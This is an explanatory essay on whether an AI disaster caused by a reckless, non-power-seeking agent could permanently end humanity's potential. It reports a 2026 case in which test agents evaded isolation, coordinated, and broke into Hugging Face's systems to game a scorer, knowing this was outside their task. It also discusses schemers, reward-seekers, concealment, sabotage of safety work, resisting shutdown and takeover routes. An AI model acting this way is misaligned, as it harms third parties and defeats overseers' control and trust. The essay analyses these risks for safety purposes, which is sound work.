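# Whether an AI catastrophe without power-seeking could be permanent

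## AI disasters without power-seeking, and what makes a catastrophe existential

An artificial intelligence (AI) system could cause a disaster without trying to gain power, for example by doing enormous damage while carrying out a narrow task. Research on extreme risks from AI has focused more on the danger that AI systems seize control from humanity and keep it. One argument for this emphasis is that humanity would recover from a disaster that no AI system was trying to prolong, but might never regain control after losing it. That argument fails if an unplanned disaster could also be permanent. Judging whether it could requires defining "permanent" and identifying what would have to go wrong.

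### Takeover, recklessness and misuse

In discussions of AI, power-seeking means gaining or keeping control over people and resources in ways that a system's designers did not intend. A system that plans well has a reason to seek control even if it doesn't value control for its own sake, because money, computing power and freedom from interference help with almost any goal.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, built a six-step argument on this idea: (1) developers become able to build systems that plan and that understand what power would do for them; (2) developers have strong incentives to build them; (3) systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to make than systems that do but still look attractive; (4) some of these power-seeking systems seek power on a scale that causes, say, a trillion dollars of damage; (5) the power-seeking grows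 until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone; and (6) this disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. In this picture, a takeover means that AI systems seize control from humanity and hold it against resistance. Holding control matters as much as seizing it because a power-seeking system, unlike the passive damage from a nuclear meltdown, would actively oppose the people trying to undo its work.

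A reckless agent is a misaligned AI system that causes serious harm while pursuing a limited task or reward, without aiming at lasting control. "Misaligned" means that the system pursues something other than what its developers intended. For example, a system running a chemical plant might switch off the safety alarms because they interrupt production, endangering the town downwind without seeking any control over it.

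Deliberate misuse differs from both because a person chooses the harm. An AI model that helps a terrorist design a pathogen may be perfectly obedient. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sorts the routes from AI to human extinction into two groups. The first is accidents and misuse, and the second is systems whose goals clash with human interests, and which resist correction and end up beyond human control. A reckless agent doesn't fit neatly into either group. Its goals are at fault, like those of the systems in the second group, but it has no strategy for staying in charge, and the damage it leaves behind looks much more like an accident.

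### The break-in at Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 is a small-scale example of recklessness. OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own, when some of them broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI and two independent research groups published their findings on 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

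The independent findings came from two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe a test of skill at exploiting software flaws. The test's builders estimated that about 30 to 40% of its targets were accidentally impossible to exploit in the intended way. Agents given an impossible task began to look for other ways to get a passing mark. About 1,200 of them, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

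The agents' motive was narrow, as far as the investigators could reconstruct it. The attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that marked the test. The agents believed that the scorer would read their records for signs of cheating, and they hoped to find clues about how it worked. OpenAI had never switched on such a check. The agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment, but they went ahead.

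The harm was limited to an intrusion into computer systems, and Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July. Activity against the company had already fallen sharply because many of the agents' runs had ended and the search had found nothing that helped with the scorer.

The case does not cleanly separate recklessness from power-seeking. The agents took control of systems that nobody had given them and looked for ways to tamper with the records of what they had done, which fits the definition of power-seeking if read literally. "Reckless" is the better description because the agents used that control to pursue a test score, and the investigators' account contains no sign that they wanted to keep control once the score was out of reach. This interpretation needs some caution. Wijk and colleagues had to hand much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, and their remit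 excluded both the extent of the security compromise and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI also reports that agents went on compromising parts of its own infrastructure until 19 July, after the period that the investigators examined.

Still, the case shows that an agent with a trivial aim can take serious actions. An agent with an equally narrow aim and access to a biological laboratory or a military network could do far more harm.

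### What "existential" means

The standard definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2012) defines it as a risk that could bring an early end to the intelligent life that arose on Earth, or could cause "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential" to develop in desirable ways. Bostrom reached this definition by grading risks on two scales, scope and severity. Scope runs from a single person, through a region and the whole living population, up to all or almost all future generations. Severity runs from barely noticeable, through endurable, to crushing, which covers death and any permanent, drastic loss in the quality of life. A risk is existential only if it is at the top of both scales. His earlier paper, *Existential Risks*, distinguishes endurable disasters, which people can recover from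 or find ways to cope with, from terminal ones, which kill their victims or cripple them irreversibly.

Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, gives a shorter version, in which existential risks are those that threaten "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He names three forms that the destruction could take, and Ord distinguishes them by what humanity gets locked into:

- extinction, a world without humans;
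- unrecoverable collapse, a world without civilisation;
- unrecoverable dystopia, a world where civilisation is intact but stuck in a terrible form with little or no value.

An existential catastrophe is the permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential, whether by extinction or by a loss that survivors cannot undo. Because the destruction must be permanent, Ord does not count "new dark ages" as existential catastrophes, though they would be terrible.

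Extinction and collapse are the existential catastrophes that a reckless agent could most easily cause by itself. A dystopia needs something to maintain it for generations, and an agent with no interest in lasting control would not do that. Humans might, if a disaster gave power to a regime that then kept it.

Terms for catastrophes below the existential level are less settled. The review *Extinction of the human species* notes that global catastrophic risks have no single precise definition and that only some global catastrophes would end in extinction. A workable threshold for a global catastrophe is the death of at least a tenth of humanity, whether or not civilisation later recovers. Collapse means the worldwide loss of industry, large-scale trade and working states. Recovery means the return of a technological civilisation able to shape its own future, even if it differs from today's,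 for example in its languages or fuels.

Swoboda and colleagues propose a narrower definition that reserves "existential" mainly for extinction, since most of the AI debate is about extinction. They complain, with some justice, that both sides use "catastrophic" and "existential" as synonyms. But if only extinction counts, any AI disaster with survivors is non-existential by definition, even if the survivors' descendants live as foragers for as long as the species lasts. Whether such a disaster is existential should depend on evidence, not on the choice of definition. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, also finds an extinction-only definition too narrow. She points to a war or pandemic after which advanced civilisation never re-emerges, a totalitarian regime that rules the whole world permanently, and climate change that permanently reduces the number of people the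 Earth can support.

### Why a death toll does not settle the matter

In a 1984 passage that Bostrom quotes at length, the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He held that the difference between the two wars is much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he thought most people believe the opposite. His reason was that only the second war takes away the rest of history. The Earth should stay habitable for something like another billion years, and civilisation is a few thousand years old.

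With today's population of about eight billion, the lesser war would leave about eighty million survivors. Parfit implicitly assumes that they or their descendants would rebuild. If they never did, most of what he thought was at stake would be lost in that war too, and the two wars would be much closer in badness than he suggests. Anyone who argues that humanity would recover from a reckless agent's disaster makes the same assumption and has to defend it.

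Bostrom supposes that the Earth supports a billion people at a time for a billion years, and that each lives for about a century. That makes 10¹⁶ future lives. Lowering the chance of an existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) would then save 100 million lives in expectation. Even the worst events of the last century look small next to these totals. Bostrom notes that the world wars and the 1918 influenza barely show on a graph of world population.

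A catastrophe can also be permanent with few deaths. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord gave "a world in chains" as an example of an existential catastrophe short of extinction, in which a totalitarian regime gains global power and nobody can ever escape it. Such a regime might kill relatively few people while taking power. An AI takeover could also be permanent with few deaths if the systems had no particular reason to kill the humans they had disempowered.

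All of this depends on a view about value. Bostrom's calculation assumes that the value of lives adds up, and that a life counts the same whenever it happens and whether or not the person exists yet. Greaves points out that philosophers dispute such assumptions. It is unclear how bad extinction would be on "person-affecting" theories, which, roughly, judge an outcome by what it does to particular people. Theories that put a very strong priority on reducing suffering may not count extinction as bad at all. Someone who holds one of these theories has less reason to care whether a catastrophe is recoverable and may care a great deal about how many people it hurts. They could consider a reckless agent that killed billions about as bad as a takeover, even if humanity could recover.

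Nobody can observe at the time whether a catastrophe is permanent, because that depends on the whole future. Greaves gives the example of a worldwide dictatorship that seems certain to last. An observer soon after its victory could not rule out that it would turn out to be short-lived. Similarly, survivors ten years after a collapse could not know whether they were living through a dark age or the end of civilisation. Anyone comparing disasters in advance therefore has to use a probability. The non-recovery probability, r, is the chance that a catastrophe, once it has happened, ends in permanent loss.

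### What decides whether a catastrophe is recoverable

Bostrom expects that civilisation would eventually be rebuilt even after a complete collapse, and he says a plausible story of permanent collapse needs "an account of why recovery would not occur". Most of the possible reasons fall under four questions, each with a different kind of evidence.

1. **Does anyone survive?** If nobody does, human recovery is impossible. Another intelligent species might evolve while the Earth remains habitable, but Bostrom thinks this far from certain, and there is no guarantee that such a species would value anything that people have reason to value. The survivors must also be numerous enough, and close enough together, to keep a population going.

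2. **Does the damage stop?** The Hugging Face attack faded when the agents' runs ended and the company shut them out. Other kinds of harm can outlast the system that began them. A pathogen goes on spreading after the agent that released it has been switched off, and governments that have started a war have reasons of their own to continue it.

3. **Can industry return?** People can survive in large numbers and still lose the means to rebuild. Ord's example, in the interview with Fitch, is a catastrophe that ruins the environment so badly that humanity remains a species of foragers forever. Whether anything short of that would do it depends on what knowledge, tools and resources remain.

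4. **Do the survivors choose better?** Course correction means that survivors learn what caused the disaster and change how they build or use AI. Without it, a rebuilt civilisation could make the same mistake again. Bostrom calls the extreme case recurrent collapse, and he thinks it needs an unusual cause: one strong enough to bring down civilisation every time, too weak to kill everyone, and able to return whenever people rebuild to a certain level. A technology that every industrial society eventually reinvents is at least a candidate. On the other side, a disaster with survivors leaves them something to learn from. One of the investigators of the July break-in, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called it "a major warning shot", and added that it might be the last.

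## The argument that humanity would recover

The argument for recovery starts from a contrast in Carlsmith's 2021 report between AI systems that fight to keep power and accidents such as plane crashes and nuclear meltdowns, whose damage "remains passive" however severe it is. Radioactive contamination is hard to contain and clean up, but it isn't trying to spread or to escape the cleanup. Carlsmith expects AI systems that don't seek power to be more like meltdowns, because they can do only as much harm as their existing power allows and won't try to keep that power when people move to stop them. He therefore finds it much harder to see why people would fail to notice, contain and correct the problem before it became existential.

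That passage is about containment. It leaves open what would happen if containment failed and a large part of humanity died. The recovery argument extends the same contrast to the aftermath, and its strongest version has four premises:

1. The damage ends when the task or the system ends. An agent with a limited goal has no reason to continue once it has succeeded or failed, and it can't continue once its computers stop.
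2. Some people survive, in large enough numbers to keep the species going.
3. Nobody intelligent opposes the rebuilding. Survivors may face ruins, hunger and disease, but no opponent watches what they do and works to undo it.
4. Survivors can find out what caused the disaster and fix it.

The conclusion is that humanity would recover, so the non-recovery probability, r, is low for a disaster that a reckless agent causes.

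Suppose an agent trades electricity for a company and finds that it earns more when rival power stations fail. It disables so many of them that grids collapse across several continents, and hundreds of millions of people die for lack of clean water, food deliveries and hospital care. The agent stops when there is no market left to trade in, and most people survive. The engineers who restart the power stations struggle with broken equipment, but nothing sabotages their repairs. Investigators read the agent's records, and governments stop giving such agents access to power grids. An agent that wanted lasting control would have had a reason to sabotage the repairs, because people with a working grid could organise against it.

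Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion also requires a fifth condition, that survivors can rebuild industry from whatever remains. The absence of an opponent is no evidence of that. All five conditions must also hold together. If each had a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be only about 59% (0.9⁵). In that case r could be as high as 41%, though it would be lower if humanity might still recover when some of the conditions fail.

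### What a scheming system would do differently

The third premise is the one that most distinguishes a reckless agent's disaster from a takeover, which would involve an intelligent opponent. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) explains why he fears schemers more than other kinds of system. A schemer is an AI that performs well in training as a way of gaining power later, for itself or for other AIs. He put the chance of producing one at about 25% if developers used the standard methods of the time to train a goal-directed model that was somewhat better than human and understood its own situation. He compares schemers with reward-seekers, which care only about their reward on the current "episode", roughly the period whose results count toward the reward in training.

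Developers have a better chance of catching a reward-seeker than a schemer. They can run an "honest test", which truthfully offers the model a reward for misbehaving. A reward-seeker will take the offer, but a schemer may turn it down because it expects to gain far more later by seeming trustworthy.

A reward-seeker also plans less far ahead than a schemer. If a takeover won't be feasible for at least six months and the episode ends sooner, the reward-seeker gains nothing by helping with one. It would even expose other AIs' plans if that earned it more reward. Schemers are also likely to be more ambitious. A system that wants as many paperclips as possible across all of time and space has a use for every resource on Earth, whereas one that has to make three to five paperclips by 5 pm can get nearly everything it wants without destroying anything.

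Schemers might also sabotage human defences long before they were able to take over, for example by planting flaws in an AI company's code or producing safety research that is meant to fail. A reward-seeker's safety research could also be bad, but Carlsmith compares it to buggy software written to impress a boss who knows nothing about programming, and the schemer's to software written to embezzle from the company.

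Carlsmith discusses the period before a takeover, but the same differences between reward-seekers and schemers would matter to survivors. After a reward-seeker's disaster, survivors would probably have records of earlier misbehaviour to learn from, and less reason than after a schemer's to suspect that their safety tools were designed to fail. Once its episode was over, the reward-seeker would have no stake in whether they rebuilt. The contrast might be smaller in practice, because a schemer that feared discovery might avoid early sabotage.

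### Agents with small ambitions

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, a 2026 analysis that its author calls speculative, makes a similar comparison for a kind of misbehaviour that current systems already show. For instance, they sometimes write code that simply returns the answers a test expects, or play down problems in their own work. The analysis uses "fitness-seeking" for motives that centre on doing well in training and evaluations, such as reward-seeking.

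Fitness-seekers are safer than schemers in several ways. They often want things that people could give them using few resources, so they have less need to disempower anyone. Copies of the same model don't share a purpose, because each cares about its own reward, and one copy would report another if doing so earned it more reward. Fitness-seekers' misbehaviour also tends to show early. An agent that cares only about its present task can't wait years for a safer opportunity, and it may not care who finds out afterwards. Their modest goals and lack of a shared purpose support the third premise of the recovery argument, and the early signs of misbehaviour support the fourth.

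In July 2026 the computer scientist Boaz Barak described a related pattern, which he called "bounded misalignment", in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* on Windows on Theory. He argues that when a current model fails at a task, the failure is related to the task. The model may follow its instructions literally but miss their purpose, or it may pursue the task so eagerly that it breaks rules any user would have wanted it to respect. It generally doesn't pretend to do the task while secretly working on an unrelated project. Barak infers that people can use some AI systems to monitor others, because the monitor and the system it watches have no common project to protect.

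Barak doesn't precisely define bounded misalignment or try to prove that most current failures fit the description. He accepts that scheming may emerge as systems become more capable, and that bounded misalignment could do extreme harm in high-stakes work, such as building the next generation of AI. He expects misalignment to grow or shrink as AI systems take over more of that work, because he thinks it very unlikely to stay exactly level. He is optimistic that developers can make it shrink.

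The break-in at Hugging Face only partly fits this picture. The agents' misconduct was closely related to their assignment, but hundreds of agents with separate, trivial goals worked together because they were all trying to find out how the scorer worked. Agents without a shared purpose can therefore still cooperate while they face the same obstacle, though they have less reason to stay together afterwards.

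### Do failures look like accidents or like goals?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure whether AI systems fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving inconsistently. They gave a model the same question many times, usually at least 30, and split its errors into two parts. Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is the scatter of its answers around that average. A model that chooses the same wrong option every time has high bias and no variance, while a model that chooses a different option on each attempt has high variance. The two parts add up to the total:

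error = bias² + variance

Their main measure is the share of the error that comes from variance, added up over all the questions in a set:

error-incoherence = (sum of variances) ÷ (sum of errors)

A score of 0 means that all of the model's mistakes are consistent, and a score of 1 means that none of them are.

The team tested Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, o3-mini and o4-mini from OpenAI, and the Qwen3 family from Alibaba. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, software repairs that automatic tests could check, and questions about safety-related attitudes. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different response on nearly every attempt. The team also trained its own small models to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function.

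The clearest result was that mistakes became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Longer reasoning usually means a harder question, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. They split them at the median length and found more inconsistency in the longer half, although both halves were about equally accurate.

Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In the optimiser experiment, larger models reduced bias faster than variance, so they learned the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

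Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI systems may sometimes cause "industrial accidents" but are less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. This would strengthen the third premise a good deal, because a system with no steady aim can't wage a campaign against survivors, but it does little for the first premise. They found that averaging several answers made o4-mini more consistent, with variance inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged. But they point out that actions in the real world are often irreversible, so an agent that opens the wrong valve can't fix the mistake by averaging it with better actions.

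A critic who posts as RobertM objected in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026) that such a ratio doesn't measure how often a system fails. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost completely incoherent even though it hardly ever made a mistake, while a rock would count as perfectly coherent because it always does the same thing. He also thinks the results on model size tend to count against the paper's emphasis, since larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones in most experiments.

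On the same page, a commenter writing as one of the paper's authors agreed that some of the text overstated what the results mean for alignment, especially for superintelligence. The commenter suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name for what the team had measured, and said they had not studied whether the errors within a single attempt are consistent with one another. Consistency within an attempt matters more for the recovery argument, because a disaster would happen in one attempt. An agent that would have acted differently on each of thirty attempts could still follow one harmful plan to the end.

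The link between long reasoning and inconsistency could also have another explanation. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that for many questions, a long chain of reasoning can plausibly justify more answers than a short one. Longer attempts would then give more varied answers because of the questions, regardless of the model.

Hägele and colleagues identify a limit to their findings that matters for reckless agents. Their tasks had clear right answers, and they believe that what they scored matched what they wanted. They worry that where a training objective is badly specified, consistent error would come to dominate as models improve, because more capable models would get better at pursuing the wrong target. Reckless agents are likely to come from badly specified objectives. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked persistently towards a passing mark rather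 than behaving at random.

The experiments support the recovery argument only modestly. They suggest that some failures will not come from an AI pursuing a goal, and survivors of such an accident would face no opponent. They provide much less evidence about agents that competently pursue a narrow goal. The tested models also date from 2025, and newer agents can work on much longer tasks.

### Where the premises can fail

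Extinction is permanent even if nothing acts to maintain it, as it was for most dinosaurs after the asteroid impact. If a disaster kills everyone, the second premise is false and it makes no difference whether the third is true. The absence of an adversary therefore can't establish recovery by itself. It does make extinction less likely, because people live in so many places that a disaster could easily miss some of them. If the original damage leaves survivors, such as submarine crews or the inhabitants of remote islands, a system that wanted humanity gone could search for them, while a reckless agent would have no reason to look.

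Some harmful processes also spread without anyone intending it. Carlsmith concedes in a footnote that pathogens, computer viruses and "grey goo" (imagined microscopic machines that consume their surroundings to copy themselves) resemble power-seeking AI more closely than contamination does, though they lack such an AI's agency and intelligence. They are counterexamples to the first premise because they can keep doing harm after the agent that released them has finished its task. A reckless agent could also leave copies of itself behind. If its job was to keep a service running, it might install backups of itself on thousands of other machines, and these would continue after someone switched off the original.

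A weaker version of the first premise still holds, namely that the damage ends when the process the agent started runs out or people stop it. That is still better than facing an intelligent opponent. A virus can evolve to evade a vaccine, but it can't find out that scientists are developing one and destroy their laboratory.

The third premise can also fail because of people. Even without a hostile AI, there could be intelligent opponents, such as an army that an accident has drawn into a war or a government that gained power in the disaster and wants to keep its rivals weak.

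The fourth premise could fail because people might notice a problem without fixing it. Redwood Research warns that early misbehaviour might never look alarming enough to make companies much more careful, although developers might also be able to use it as evidence for a pause or for more expensive safety measures. Developers could also make things worse by training a model against the bad behaviour they have seen, which might teach it to hide the behaviour instead of giving it up. Redwood Research's earlier post *Fitness-Seekers* describes how a company in a race must choose between deploying a visibly misaligned model, training harder against the warning signs, and losing. Survivors of a global catastrophe would have much stronger reasons to change course than a company with an embarrassing test result, but whether they would do so depends partly on politics and can't be settled by looking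 at the agent's motives.

### When a limited goal stops being limited

The hardest cases for the third premise are agents that start out reckless and then behave like power-seekers. The simplest is an agent that resists interference until its task is done. Carlsmith notes that a model that cares only about the current episode may still hide its misalignment if people would otherwise shut it down partway through. If the episode is long, this can look much like a schemer's patient strategy. Such resistance need not prevent recovery, because the agent has no reason to resist once the episode ends. But an agent that held off its operators for a month could do enough damage in that time to make the loss permanent.

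Much therefore depends on how long an episode is. Redwood Research thinks an agent that collects its reward after one small piece of work is unlikely to have time to disempower humanity first. If the agent treats its whole period of use as a single episode, taking control becomes a much more plausible way to earn a high reward. Companies have commercial reasons to train agents on long tasks, so the protection that short episodes provide may weaken over time.

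A goal can also seem to have a time limit when it has none. Carlsmith imagines a model that wants the number recording its reward never to change. The task that earned the reward might take an afternoon, but protecting a number in a database never ends, so the model would have a reason to keep power indefinitely. Even a request to solve a mathematical problem correctly could lead a very powerful system to seize large amounts of computing power to check its answer again and again.

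Redwood Research goes further, arguing that a sufficiently capable fitness-seeker might seize control as the most reliable way to get what it wanted. It might do so even if its wants were easy to satisfy, because the people who could grant them are unpredictable and might change their minds. The author partly shares the doubt that a desire for reward on one episode would lead directly to taking over the world. The risk depends on capability. A weak agent would do better by cooperating, but limited ambition would offer little protection against a system that could easily take over.

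An agent's motives could also change while it is in use. In Redwood Research's account, only one copy of a model needs to adopt an ambitious long-term goal, perhaps by chance, because someone gave it an unusually ambitious task, or because it started to reflect on what it wants after finding that nobody was giving out rewards any more. It could then pass the goal to other copies through shared memory files, messages or further training. Such goals may spread more easily because an agent with a long-term goal gains from recruiting others, while an agent that cares only about its current reward usually doesn't. The author considers this the most plausible route to a direct and catastrophic loss of control over AI systems inside the companies that build them, but describes all such routes as implausible at present.

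A disaster could itself cause such a change. Redwood Research suggests that an agent that has covered up one problem may then hide the cover-up, and that each time it has more to lose if discovered. By the same logic, an agent that had accidentally killed thousands of people would have far more to hide than one that had cheated on a test. If it cared at all about what happened after its task, it might begin to obstruct the investigation, which would undermine the fourth premise as well as the third.

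The "deployment influence-seeker" is even harder to classify. It is a fitness-seeker that wants to be the system people choose to use, and Redwood Research considers it the kind closest to a schemer. It has a reason to hide its own misbehaviour and that of other copies, because exposure could lead developers to retrain or withdraw the model. After a disaster, it might help people restore power stations and data centres, since it can have influence only if somebody is running it. But it might also conceal its part in causing the disaster, which would make it harder to learn what went wrong.

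Real systems may have several of these motives at once. For a mixed system, Carlsmith suggests asking whether it would fake good behaviour on an honest test, support a takeover that happened after its episode ended, or sabotage safety work. The recovery argument also depends on whether the system would still have a goal that the survivors' rebuilding could frustrate, and the means to act on it.

A defender of the argument could reply that an agent whose motives have changed is no longer reckless, so the third premise still holds for reckless agents. That is correct, but it makes the argument less useful for prediction. Anyone comparing the risks in advance has to estimate how likely an agent with limited goals today is to still have them when the disaster happens. If Redwood Research is right about what very capable fitness-seekers would do, that likelihood falls as AI systems become more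 powerful.

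## Physical and biological damage that could kill everyone

About 8.3 billion people are alive today. A disaster that killed 99.99% of them would leave about 830,000, and one that killed 99.9999% would leave about 8,300. No disaster in recorded history has come close to killing either share. The 1918 influenza killed between 1 and 5% of the world's population, according to estimates in *Extinction of the human species*. The second premise of the recovery argument, that enough people survive to keep the species going, therefore seems to hold for most disasters. It would fail only if an unplanned disaster could reach almost everyone, including people hiding far from its source.

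### How few survivors would be too few

Conservation biologists call the smallest population with a good chance of lasting a "minimum viable population". The number depends on the chance and the length of time chosen. *Minimum viable population size* (Traill, Bradshaw and Brook) converted 30 years of published estimates to a common standard and found a median of 4,169 individuals across 212 species, with a 95% confidence interval of 3,577 to 5,129. *Minimum viable population sizes and global extinction risk are unrelated* (Brook, Traill and Bradshaw) simulated the populations of 1,198 species and found a lower median of 1,377, for a 90% chance of lasting a century. Its estimates varied widely between species.

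These medians are therefore a loose guide to any one species. *Pragmatic population viability targets in a rapidly changing world* (Traill, Brook and colleagues) concluded that populations need thousands of individuals, not hundreds, for an acceptable chance of surviving environmental shocks. But a population below the threshold may be in danger and still survive, and one objection in the debate around Brook et al. (2011) was that the data did not justify giving less conservation money to groups with fewer than 5,000 members.

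Some estimates for humans come from research on space colonies, and they differ even more. *Mars Colonization* cites an estimate by Impey that a colony beyond Earth would need at least 5,000 people to survive in the long term. *Challenges for the human immune system after leaving Earth* describes a simulation in which 22 people were enough for a Mars settlement. The simulation's standard for survival was much easier to meet, because the settlement only had to keep at least ten members, or return to that number within 18 months, for 28 years, which is about one human generation. Over many generations, a small group loses genetic variety by chance, and the descendants of a few founders share whatever harmful genes those founders carried.

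Salotti (2020), in *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet*, treated labour, rather than genes, as the limit on how small a settlement could be. He compared the hours settlers would need to work to stay alive with the hours they had. Larger groups have an advantage because several people can share what one person builds. Survivors on Earth would have air to breathe, but they could also have too few hours for the work they needed to do.

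If the threshold is 5,000 people, a disaster would have to kill 99.99994% of humanity to bring the population below it. If the threshold is 1,377, the figure rises to 99.99998%.

These totals can mislead, because it also matters where the survivors are. Suppose a disease spared one person in a million at random, through some rare inherited resistance. A city of ten million would have ten survivors, and most towns would have none. The 8,300 people left in the world might never find one another and could die out, even if that many people living together would be enough to sustain a population. If the same number survived because the disaster missed one group of islands, they would still have their families, boats and gardens, and could do quite well.

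### Why the last fraction is hard to reach

For a disease, the death toll depends on how many people catch it and how many of those die. If *N* is the population, *a* is the share of people infected and *f* is the share of infected people who die, then:

survivors = *N* × (1 − *a* × *f*)

A disease that killed 99.99% of the people it infected, but infected only 99% of humanity, would leave about 84 million people alive. Nearly all of them would never have caught it, so a deadlier disease that infected the same share of people would leave almost as many survivors. To leave fewer than 5,000, the share of people infected and the share of those infected who die would both have to exceed 99.99994%.

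It would also be hard for other disasters to kill everyone. People live in deserts, on mountains, in the Arctic and on small islands, and the same flood, fire or crop failure rarely affects all of these places. People also respond to danger by closing harbours, moving, storing food and looking for treatments. To cause human extinction, a disaster would have to reach people everywhere and kill them despite these responses.

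*Extinction of the human species* cites an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues that the annual chance of human extinction from natural causes is below 1 in 870,000, based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived. The review also cites Baum, who cautions that modern civilisation has weaknesses that earlier humans did not have. The estimate also does not cover risks from technologies that did not exist for most of human history.

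### RAND's search for a route to extinction

In 2025 Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Vermeer summarised it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. The team hypothesised that people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread for anyone to describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove that hypothesis.

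They counted only human extinction, so a global catastrophe or the collapse of society did not qualify if anyone survived. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone and left aside whether it would want to. They examined nuclear war, pathogens and climate change because people commonly regard all three as existential threats.

The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. They considered governments giving AI a role in launch decisions, AI deceiving the people who make those decisions, and AI gaining unauthorised control of the weapons. The world has more than 12,000 warheads, but people are too dispersed for the explosions to hit everyone, and the warheads are too few to irradiate all usable farmland. Vermeer adds that a nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests, would probably leave survivors too.

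The findings on pathogens were less reassuring. Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species, and he notes that a disease with 99.99% lethality would leave more than 800,000 alive. But the team judged that a deliberately designed biological threat could probably come close to total lethality. The main obstacle was that some communities would isolate themselves once they understood the danger. An AI would have to reach them or kill them in some other way while the power stations and data centres it depended on were losing their staff. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the team's conclusion that they could not determine whether the scenario was a likely extinction risk but could not rule it out.

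The team concluded that ordinary warming would not cause extinction, even if AI accelerated it, because people would move to places that remained habitable, including the poles. Greenhouse gases far more powerful than carbon dioxide could make the whole planet uninhabitable, and some last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes would be enough, which is less than the mass of plastic that people make each year. The team called this "a true extinction threat" and a possible disproof of their hypothesis, though they found it unclear how AI would be instrumental in causing it.

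From these cases they drew up a list of four things that an AI would need in order to wipe out humanity:

- the objective of causing extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing for long enough to succeed;
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it.

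Vermeer writes that an AI without all four would fail, and that none of the team's extinction scenarios "could happen by accident". The full report, as The Sociable quotes it, says extinction was implausible "unless an actor was intentionally seeking that outcome".

Current AI systems appear to fall short of these requirements. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged today's systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control. They would need to improve at long-term planning, hiding their actions, getting access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown, among other abilities. A reckless agent could do serious harm with only some of these. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face gained access to outside systems, but investigators found no long-term plan.

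### How far the findings support recovery

A reckless agent does not have the objective that RAND lists first, so it has no reason to hunt down survivors, which considerably strengthens the argument for recovery. It would probably fail the last requirement too, because if it helped bring down the electricity supply, it would stop when its own data centre lost power. It would have no reason to prepare for that unless its task depended on doing so.

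There is an important gap between this result and the conclusion that humanity would recover, because RAND deliberately excluded collapse. The non-recovery probability, *r*, has two parts:

*r* = *e* + (1 − *e*) × *c*

Here *e* is the chance that the disaster leaves no viable population, and *c* is the chance that a viable population survives but never recovers. If *e* is 0.1% and *c* is 20%, then *r* is about 20%, almost all of it from *c*. RAND's findings are evidence that *e* is low for a reckless agent, but they aren't much evidence about *c*. The team also warned that a much smaller population would be less able to withstand later natural disasters. Extinction could therefore come many years after an accident that left a viable population.

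Vermeer also thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four capabilities, "perhaps even unintentionally". An extinction could therefore begin with an accident at an AI company, even if the AI could not cause it by accident. Developers might, perhaps through recklessness, make a mistake in training that gives a system the aim of killing everyone, and the system might then pursue that aim deliberately rather than recklessly.

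Critics of the study object that a very capable AI would not limit itself to the three hazards that RAND chose. This is a fair objection to the broad hypothesis, because three examples cannot show that no technology would ever allow an AI to kill everyone, and people cannot reliably predict what something much cleverer than its designers would invent. The objection is weaker against the claim about accidents, because an unfamiliar technology would still have to reach people whom nobody was trying to kill.

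They also argue that an AI could cause extinction without being able to kill everyone at once. Conquerors usually kill enough people to make resistance seem hopeless. The Netherlands, a country of about nine million, surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. An AI that had gained control over humanity in a similar way could then take as long as it needed to kill everyone. This is a good reason not to treat RAND's conclusion as an estimate of the total extinction risk from AI. But because the scenario is a takeover, it adds to the concern about power-seeking systems without giving any reason to think that a reckless agent could do the same.

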